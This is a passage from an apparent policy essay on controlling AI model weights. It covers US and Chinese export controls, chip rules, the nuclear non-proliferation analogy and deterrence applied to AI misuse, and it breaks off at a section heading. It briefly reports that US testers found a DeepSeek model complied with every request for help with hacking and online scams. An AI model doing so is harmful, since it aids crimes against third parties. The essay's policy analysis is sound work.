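The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that this showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Officials may instead have lifted the controls because they got the safeguards they wanted. Either way, the episode shows that a government can make a closed developer withdraw a model within hours, which nobody can do with an open one. But a short suspension prevents little harm. In the invented example, a three-week delay averts about 0.04 attacks.

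In July, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which displaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, a little over six weeks after the directive. A foreign developer could clearly offer a substitute for some of what Washington had briefly switched off, although other tests put Kimi K3 months behind.

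### Banning the use of Chinese models

In July, American officials considered a ban on Chinese open models. It would be a poor defence against misuse, because only those who obey the law, such as banks, would delete their copies. Hackers would keep theirs, and developers in China would continue publishing models.

A ban could still protect the companies themselves. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that US government testers found significant security vulnerabilities in Chinese models, and that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. A bank or a power company has reason to be careful about the vulnerabilities. The weak safeguards mostly endanger other people, and a ban on American users would not reduce that danger. CNAS opposes a blanket ban and prefers more testing, along with measures that deny Chinese developers what they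 need to build models.

Enforcement would be difficult too. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement such a ban. Cheung and Wang report that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A company may therefore not know that a model it uses is derived from a Chinese one.

### Chips, smuggling and rented computing power

The case for controlling chips is better, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-chosen controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and run frontier models, and give the United States time to expand allied supply. DeepSeek's founder says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and Huawei can make only a fraction of what American chip plants can, according to CEPA, another think tank.

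Chinese developers have found ways round the controls. CNAS lists smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation of American models. Smuggling breaks the law, but renting chips abroad generally did not. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used over the internet, so the chips did not have to enter China. The Commerce Department had held in several opinions since 2009 that its powers did not cover cloud services, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. That position is hard to reconcile with the June directive, which treated access to a model on Anthropic's servers as an export.

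IAPS estimates that remote access could raise China's computing power by at least 60% in 2026. If chips and algorithms together bring a fifteenfold gain each year, the rate used in the last section, a 60% increase is worth about two months of progress. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that closing the remote-access loophole completely would add months, not years, to China's lag.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap by restricting chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, roughly the power of 760 Nvidia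 H100s, a chip from 2022. Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Training a leading model takes many times more than 760 chips, so the limit would catch any serious attempt. It would not affect a criminal gang that rents a single server to run a downloaded model. The weak point is probably the word "knows", since a Chinese developer can act through a company whose ownership is hard to trace.

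The United States has also both loosened and tightened its controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Ten months later, the bureau restricted the renting of chips abroad.

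Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but argues, with DeepSeek as its main example, that developers adapt by making their algorithms more efficient. This is a good reason not to expect chip controls to stop China, but a weaker reason not to use them for delay, because a developer with better algorithms could do still more with better chips. An article in Just Security similarly concludes that the controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI.

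### China's own restrictions

The non-compliance objection has an international version, which holds that rules would restrict democracies while China does as it likes. An article in Lawfare, an American journal of law and security, calls it a fallacy that the United States must avoid regulating AI because China won't regulate it. Events in 2026 partly support the article's position.

Chinese legal scholars have been working out a tiered approach to open models. Under a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University, described by Cheung and Wang, developers would register basic open technology with the authorities, frontier technology would face security reviews and export controls, and technology central to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer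 systems. In July, the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS.

On 16 October, China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports. It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft also targets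 top-ranked models.

China's draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a developer's own service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would thus let foreigners use a model on a Chinese company's servers but limit who can hold a copy. In June, the United States had restricted use as well.

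It is too early to count on any of this. The controls are a draft, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download the week after they appeared. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Much of the revision seems meant to protect Chinese secrets and industry, not foreigners who might suffer an attack. The motive doesn't affect the delay calculation. In the invented example, if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models and the wait for an open equivalent grew from six months to a year, an American developer that withheld its weights would avert 0.75 attacks instead of 0.375.

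China also has strong reasons to keep publishing open models. They attract foreign users who would not trust a Chinese company's servers, and they let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to popular models. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication has little effect on China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use such models on a threatening scale and the United States has better models. That may be right about states, but the argument leaves out criminal groups that can rent servers and have no better models of their own.

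### What controls cost

Even effective controls take models away from people who would have used them well. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access, stifle American research and do little about misuse at home. Controls can also damage the safety work they are meant to support. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that American rules against the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. The rules could, for example, hinder testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, because this testing requires experts to share some of that knowledge, possibly across borders.

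If American developers hold back, many users will turn to Chinese models. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen. CEPA reports that startups in the United States and Europe are switching too. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's approach with Huawei's strategy in telecoms, because China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and gains from users' dependence. The comparison is imperfect. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government does, while customers of a closed American model can lose access, as Anthropic's foreign users discovered in June.

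Controls also concentrate power in the companies that hold the weights and in the officials who decide what they may release. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter stressed the danger from companies, and the danger from officials has grown since. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for American models, under a framework that the government has not published. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether developers may share them with other governments. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants it to rest on a statute and a transparent process.

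Of the drawbacks of such rules, the restriction on free speech is the hardest to assess. Bernstein wrote his program to express an idea, and other mathematicians could read its instructions. Nobody reads trillions of weights for their meaning, so a developer's claim that publishing them is speech seems weaker, though courts could still see it as the publication of research. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unresolved and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. In American law these usually include a quick decision and prompt court review. Anthropic received the June directive with no specific account of the danger and had to comply at once.

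## The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

Governments have tried for eighty years to keep nuclear weapons from states and groups that would ignore the rules, and have had more success than many of them expected. This is why people who want to control model weights often propose a nuclear-style treaty or inspectorate for AI. Whether one would work depends on why nuclear controls succeeded, and much of the reason is the physics of uranium and plutonium.

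### How non-proliferation works

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons use about 90%. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and separate it chemically from the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb.

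Those few kilograms account for most of the cost. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, spent more than 80% of its budget on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made fissile material. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, took about 4%. Learning how a bomb works therefore saves a state only a small part of the effort. It still has to spend years building a large plant that foreign intelligence services can look for.

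The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five states that already had the bomb keep it: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire one and let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

Export controls and the superpowers' influence over their allies made the treaty stronger. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. These controls made the bomb harder to get. The United States also gave European and Asian allies less reason to want one by repeating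 its promises to defend those that gave up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in the Warsaw Pact.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, according to Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group. They are the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

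Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. Of these, China, India and Israel have it now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. The list also left out two countries that did, Pakistan and North Korea.

Many other states abandoned nuclear weapons or plans for them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory in the 1990s. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya all explored or began weapons programmes, then stopped. Non-proliferation has done much less to shrink the arsenals of states that kept the bomb. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

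It is hard to say how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, since the forecasts may have been too gloomy. McNamara also expected the cost of a bomb to fall by a factor of two to five. Japan and Germany could have afforded one at almost any price, but they had American protection and good reasons not to want a bomb. Governments have no equivalent reluctance about AI. Giving up advanced AI might leave a government less able to run its hospitals and factories, which is not true of giving up nuclear weapons.

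The treaty is also under strain. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that members failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran never acquiring nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. Members still expressed general support for the treaty, which stays in force without a final document.

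### Soviet spies, the Khan network and North Korea

Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project learned about as much as spying could have given them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had thought the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed they lacked good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had been buying up the best of the known supplies, chiefly in the Belgian Congo.

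But the Soviets seized uranium in Germany, opened mines in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and used prison labour to build a reactor and a separation plant in the Urals. Historians usually say the spying saved them a year or two. The shortage of uranium probably slowed them too, but it could not stop a state that controlled so much territory and labour.

According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the key ideas in AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A leading project that put off its safety work until just before it built a very powerful system would then have little time to do it. If anything, the comparison understates the problem for weights. The Soviets needed four years to build a bomb from the design Fuchs gave them, whereas a spy who copies a model's weights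 already has the finished product.

The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole uranium enrichment technology and later supplied it to others. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company involved in a European project to enrich uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that are much smaller and cheaper to run than the equipment at Oak Ridge. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs and knowledge of who sold the parts. Export controls at the time covered complete plants better than parts such as valves and motors, and Pakistan bought many components from European firms. Even with government funding throughout, it took about a decade to make weapons-grade uranium. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

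From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in countries including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Libya bought the most complete package, reportedly for about $100 million. It ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and received a bomb design. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up the programme. In about six years of dealing with the network, it had run only a few small groups of centrifuges. Libya had money and a bomb design, but too few engineers who could make the centrifuges work.

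North Korea is the clearest failure. It had its own uranium mines and a small reactor at Yongbyon that could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 IAEA inspectors took chemical samples that contradicted its account of how often it had separated plutonium. The inspections worked, but nobody had a good way to act on the results, since a war could have destroyed Seoul. A deal with the United States froze plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. It collapsed after the Americans accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, for which the Khan network had supplied technology. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

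Controls helped delay North Korea's first test until 21 years after it joined the treaty, and the freeze accounted for eight of those years. They delayed the Soviet Union by perhaps a few years and helped stop Libya altogether. Withholding equipment mattered more when the state's industry was weaker. Khan's network was a private business with few members, but it could sell only to governments because nobody else could have used its products. A private network distributing model weights could supply anyone who has a server. It would not need workshops like those Khan's network used in Malaysia, and authorities could not catch it by stopping a ship.

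### Chips, fissile material and weights

The main argument for a nuclear-style system is that advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on scarce physical inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mostly criticize the analogy but accept this part of it. Training an advanced model requires advanced chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips that would build on existing export controls. Belfield also proposes an international agency that would monitor national rules on AI, as the IAEA monitors nuclear material.

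Chips and weights have very different properties, though, so it helps to compare each of them with fissile material separately.

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Each kilogram takes more enrichment or reactor time | Each chip takes more manufacturing | Almost nothing |
| Physical size | A few kilograms for a bomb, but a large plant to make them | A large data centre to train a leading model, one server to run many open ones | A portable drive |
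| Detectability | Radioactive, and plants leave chemical traces | Large data centres are conspicuous, single servers are not | Very low once someone has a private copy |
| Civilian value | High in reactor fuel, low at weapons grade | Very high | Very high |
| Ownership | Mostly states and closely supervised companies | Mostly private companies | Private companies, and anyone who downloads an open model |
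| Amount needed for a given ability | Nearly fixed | Falls every year | Falls as small models catch up with older, larger ones |

Fissile material and chips are most alike in the first row. Both take specialised factories to make, so a supplier can withhold either one, which is why chip controls can work at all. But chips are closer to centrifuges than to uranium, because training a model does not use them up. A state that gets ten thousand chips past the controls can train one model after another with them, whereas each bomb needs its own plutonium.

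A bigger difference is that civilian uses are harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero say that nuclear power requires neither bomb-grade enrichment nor plutonium extraction, so a supplier can help a country build reactors while forbidding both. The separation is not quite that clean, because some countries extract plutonium for civilian fuel, and enriching uranium to reactor grade already takes most of the work of reaching weapons grade, which is one reason Iran's centrifuges have caused so much trouble. But inspectors can at least measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas no similar measurement on a chip would show whether it was helping to design a drug or a poison.

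Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use a 1987 treaty to show what physical measurement can do. The treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because methods for looking inside a neural network do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. Baker thinks verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if it concentrates on chips and governments develop the methods early. The two views are compatible, because inspectors might well be able to establish how many chips a data centre has and how long it ran them without being able to say what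 the resulting model can do.

The last row of the table may matter most in the long run. Physics limits how far engineers can reduce the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make the same computing power three times as effective each year. At that rate, if a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3,700 chips of the same kind in three years and about 410 in five. After roughly four and a half years, the number would fall below the limit of about 760 H100 chips in the American rule of November 2026. The rate comes from past language models and may not last, but even half that progress would eventually make a fixed limit ineffective. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would subject more universities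 and ordinary businesses to the rule.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, presents an economic model of this process. As costs fall, more actors find a dangerous ability worth acquiring, and the burden of enforcement grows even if the policy stays the same. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools delay proliferation for a limited time. Governments can extend the delay by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors to watch increases.

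Nuclear technology also became cheaper, as Khan's centrifuges showed, yet the bomb did not spread to 25 states. Falling costs therefore do not guarantee proliferation, but they do make it depend more on what states want, which is discouraging for AI.

Chips may be a flawed equivalent of fissile material, but model weights have no equivalent among nuclear materials. A developer spends the money, uses the scarce chips and could attract an inspector's attention during training, before the finished weights exist. In this respect the weights are more like a finished bomb than like plutonium, except that their owner can copy them in minutes. Unlike someone who steals a warhead, someone who steals a set of weights can give a copy to every ally, customer or sympathiser, while the victim still has the original and may not notice the theft. Computing power limits how many copies they can run at once,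 but not how many people can have one.

Comparing model weights to a finished weapon, such as a nuclear warhead, fits cyberattacks better than biological attacks. Someone with the weights would still have to do a lot of laboratory work before a virus could hurt anyone.

### Why the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to give up its monopoly. The Baruch Plan, which the American representative Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, would have given an international authority control of the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have surrendered its bombs only after inspections and controls were in place. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes the Soviet side of the deal as accepting intrusive inspections immediately in exchange for a promise. Negotiations continued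 until 1949, when the Soviet nuclear test ended any real prospect of a central authority. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a much weaker body.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study these attempts from 1944 to 1951. According to Hatz, they blame the failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. They also find it encouraging that the shock of the bomb made respectable some proposals that would normally have sounded naive, and that for a few years influential people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly on the bomb.

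In a 2025 study for RAND, Boudreaux and colleagues explain why the 1968 treaty was possible when the earlier Baruch Plan was not. The Soviets saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in American dominance. By the 1960s, each superpower could badly hurt the other, and both were better off if fewer additional states got the bomb. The treaty let them keep their own weapons while stopping others from getting them, and it did not require the superpowers to trust each other. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, notes that the powers concluded many nuclear agreements during periods of intense distrust and even active conflict.

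Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like and see a benefit in restraint. The situation now looks more like 1946. The United States leads in chips and is some months ahead in models. A freeze would preserve that lead, so China would have the same reason to refuse as the Soviets had.

There may be room for a narrower agreement, though. Neither government gains from a criminal group or a cult being able to make a virus, just as neither superpower gained from another nuclear state on its border. They could keep their best models and agree to withhold the weights of models that fail certain biological tests. China's draft export controls of October 2026 already point towards limits on who may hold a copy, although mainly for China's own reasons. Such an agreement would be unfair to everyone else,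 much as the NPT is, whose critics have long complained that it divides the world into haves and have-nots.

### The dispute over the analogy

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw explicitly on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and found 43. They cover four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security and strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. An "IAEA for AI" is among the most common ideas, but most of the analyses that discuss it stress its limits. Writers on domestic regulation are more optimistic, probably because the safety rules for a nuclear power station have less to do with geopolitics.

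Hatz defends the analogy against critics who say that the two technologies are too different. On this view, the analogy can be useful even if it doesn't supply a template for AI policy. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that people can use to describe how AI differs. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made similar ones about nuclear technology. Even where the analogy fails, we can learn from it. If a policy worked for uranium because of a property that software lacks, identifying that property helps us understand what an AI policy would need.

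This is right, and the comparison of chips with fissile material is an example, but the argument defends only scholars who check where the analogy fails. Ministers who ask for an IAEA for AI have usually not checked. Hatz's sample may also make the method look better than it is, because the review excluded works that discuss the analogy without recommending anything.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue against using the analogy for policy. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of splitting the atom is in weapons, and that no input to AI is as easy for its owners to keep from others as plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already get around the controls, Chinese companies may eventually replicate the technology, and better algorithms reduce the need for it. Finally, they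 say that a state either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude old one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is.

Their argument about excludability is strong against permanent containment but weaker against delay, which they concede export controls can provide. They also describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which leaves out the security guarantees. A cartel alone would hardly explain why Japan and Germany have no bomb.

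The argument about continuous value holds for competition between states, where last year's model is worth less because a rival has this year's, but it is much less persuasive for small groups. If a model can guide a competent group through making a dangerous virus, it can still do so after better models come out, until defences improve. For that group, the model's value depends on reaching a threshold of ability, as a bomb's does. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they consider this unproven.

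They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and on existing regulators in each industry. This approach is sensible for companies that want to sell safe products, but it offers little protection against someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it.

In a newer criticism, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the debate has neglected three subjects: who has the authority to act, how safety works in each field, and how calling AI a new Manhattan Project affects policy. Gibbons finds the comparison partly helpful on authority. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Many Americans are uncomfortable with the president's power, and some other nuclear states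 require more than one person to agree to a launch.

The harm from releasing a model, however, depends on what many users later do with it. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say that nuclear weapons have nothing comparable to the public release of a powerful and improvable technology. This is a serious problem for anyone drafting an NPT for AI. The nuclear states promise in the treaty not to transfer their weapons to anyone, whereas a company that releases open weights makes them available to everyone. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. That would give a government a reason to supervise its developers, provided other governments could prove where a harmful model came from.

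In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) raises a different worry, that such analogies are comforting. People who compare AI with the nuclear arms race know that the world survived that race, so the comparison implies a happy ending for AI even if no one intends it to.

### What carries over for states and for small groups

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that could do serious and broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor. Training the most advanced models fits this description fairly well, and states and very large companies are the ones that do it. Supplier controls on chips, inspections of large data centres and a bargain between the leading powers could all carry over from nuclear non-proliferation,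 though the delays they cause would be much shorter than North Korea's 21 years.

Security guarantees could also have an AI equivalent, which would be guaranteed access to models. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, combines domestic safety rules, wide sharing of AI's benefits and limits on what non-members can buy. A middle-sized country might decide not to build its own frontier model if it could rely on someone else's. It would have to trust that offer, and the American directive that cut off every user of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gives it reason for doubt.

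Small groups have been a minor problem for nuclear non-proliferation because they cannot make fissile material. The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted nuclear weapons and bought a sheep station in Western Australia where it hoped to mine uranium, but it made no progress. States' control over fissile material protected people from the cult whether or not anyone knew it existed.

Restricting access to weights gives the same protection until somebody publishes them. An agreement between a few states can therefore help a great deal against small groups, but it has to be much closer to perfect than the NPT. Four states outside the treaty have nuclear weapons, and the system survives because none of them gives them to others, but a single developer can end the protection everywhere by publishing a dangerous model.

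Once the models have spread, governments can still follow the nuclear precedent by controlling whatever remains scarce. Sytsma argues that governments should use the time they gain to build defences around the inputs needed to turn an AI ability into harm, since these may stay scarce for longer than the models. Vermeer likewise looks to the governance of genetic engineering as a possible model for AI that is both accessible and dangerous. In biology, a list of DNA sequences that suppliers sell only after checks could partly serve the same purpose as the nuclear trigger list. There is much less to control in cyberattacks, since the main physical input is computing power and one rented server may be enough.

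## The comparison with mutually assured destruction

A government that can't stop someone from getting a weapon can still try to deter them from using it. The United States and the Soviet Union never fired their nuclear weapons at each other, partly because each expected to be destroyed in return. Some people hope that powerful AI models would produce a similar standoff if enough people had them. Under a more developed proposal, states would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Both ideas depend on conditions for deterrence that strategists identified during the Cold War.

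### What a threat of punishment needs

Deterrence is older than the bomb. According to a lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), criminal lawyers coined the word for preventing acts by threatening to punish them. A court has to catch a thief before it can punish one, and it has to take away something the thief would miss. A state has a further problem, because its attacker may destroy the means of punishment first. Five conditions follow:

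1. The defender can identify the attacker.
2. The attacker values something that the defender can reach.
3. The defender can still retaliate after suffering the attack.
4. The attacker believes that the defender would do so.
5. Both sides know which act would bring retaliation.

In the 1950s, many people overlooked the third condition and assumed that a few hydrogen bombs would make any country safe. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) examined a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers were dispersed and well sheltered, he put the chance of one surviving a Soviet attack at around one in a million. A surviving bomber would still need an order to retaliate, enough fuel, a way past the air defences and a target that shelters did not protect. If a bomber had a 90% chance of clearing each of these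 five hurdles, counting survival, it would complete its mission 59% of the time. At 70% each, that falls to 17%. The superpowers later made retaliation much more certain by putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos.

The fourth condition is difficult to meet because retaliation can't undo the attack, so an attacker may doubt that the defender would go through with it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how to make such threats believable, for example by having the defender commit itself in advance. The American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed many of them, and the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war. Schelling also pointed out that a threat must come with an assurance that the defender won't punish restraint, because someone who expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

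### Comparing the expected gain with the expected loss

Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, set out what an attacker has to weigh: the value of the objective, the chance of achieving it, the possible responses and their costs, and how likely each response is. Punishment raises the expected cost, while denial lowers the chance of success. The Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a simple version of this comparison. If we split the chance of punishment into the chance of finding the attacker and the chance of then retaliating, a threat deters an attack when:

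**chance of success × gain < chance of attribution × chance of retaliation × loss**

The figures below are invented, and the gains and losses are in the attacker's own terms.

| Attacker | Chance of success × gain | Attribution × retaliation × loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 720 | Yes |
| Small group | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 | No |
| Small group facing better defences | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 | Yes |

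The state has so much to lose that the threat would deter it even if the chance of attribution fell to 7%. The group has little to lose, perhaps because it owns almost nothing and some members are willing to die. Even if investigators were certain to identify it, its expected loss would rise only to 8, still less than its expected gain of 10. Better defences could still deter the group.

A model that helps attackers can undo this, because the threat no longer deters the group once its chance of success rises above 0.04. AI may also make attackers harder to identify. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits of communication. If the chance of attribution fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the group's expected loss would fall to 2.4, and even the better defences in the last row would not be enough to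 deter it.

Schelling's point about assurance also applies here, because only the extra loss from attacking deters the state. Suppose the state believed it had a 70% chance of suffering the same loss even if it did nothing. Attacking would raise that chance to 72%, adding an expected loss of only 20, which is less than the gain of 50. The state would attack, even though the punishment is as severe as before.

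### Terrorists and "rogue states"

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government argued that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists who seek death and have no territory to defend. That argument holds for some individuals. A group may even want retaliation if it expects being bombed to win it recruits, in which case the punishment counts as a benefit in the inequality.

Most large plots also need people who want to live, though, such as financiers, suppliers and recruiters. If fear of prison keeps them away, the attack is less likely to succeed. People who are willing to die for a cause usually don't want to die in a failed attack, so denial can deter them too.

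A paper from NSI (2024), an American research company, reviews four models of deterring terrorists, and they suit AI misuse to different degrees:

- **Punishment and denial** are the approaches already described.
- **Triadic deterrence** threatens a state that shelters the group. A version for AI would threaten governments whose developers publish dangerous weights. They have plenty to lose, but someone would have to trace the harm to a particular model.
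- **Deterrence by delegitimisation** tries to persuade a group's supporters that mass killing violates their own beliefs. It might reduce the gain an attacker expects, but it has little to offer against a gang that wants money.
- **Cumulative deterrence** wears an opponent down through repeated responses over many years. It accepts that some attacks will happen in the meantime, which may be tolerable for ordinary hacking but not for engineered pandemics.

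The cult Aum Shinrikyo had a good deal to lose, including its companies and thousands of members, and the threat of punishment was credible. But it was already expecting a police raid when it attacked the Tokyo subway, so its leaders had little assurance that restraint would save them.

The argument that "rogue states" cannot be deterred is weaker. A state that breaks rules on acquiring weapons may still fear the consequences of using them. Iraq had chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them against the American-led coalition, which had threatened severe retaliation. Other considerations may have contributed, but the outcome suggests that such governments do not simply ignore threats. North Korea broke its promise not to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, and its leaders would risk losing their capital, their army and their own lives if they did.

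Deterring such a state from less visible acts is harder. In the example above, deterrence fails if the state thinks its chance of being identified is below about 6%, which is conceivable for a biological attack that looks like a natural outbreak. Deterrence also works poorly against theft. North Korean hackers keep stealing, and one reason may be that their country is already under such heavy sanctions that more would make little difference. A threat to punish North Korea for stealing model weights would face the same problem.

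### Why many holders would not deter one another

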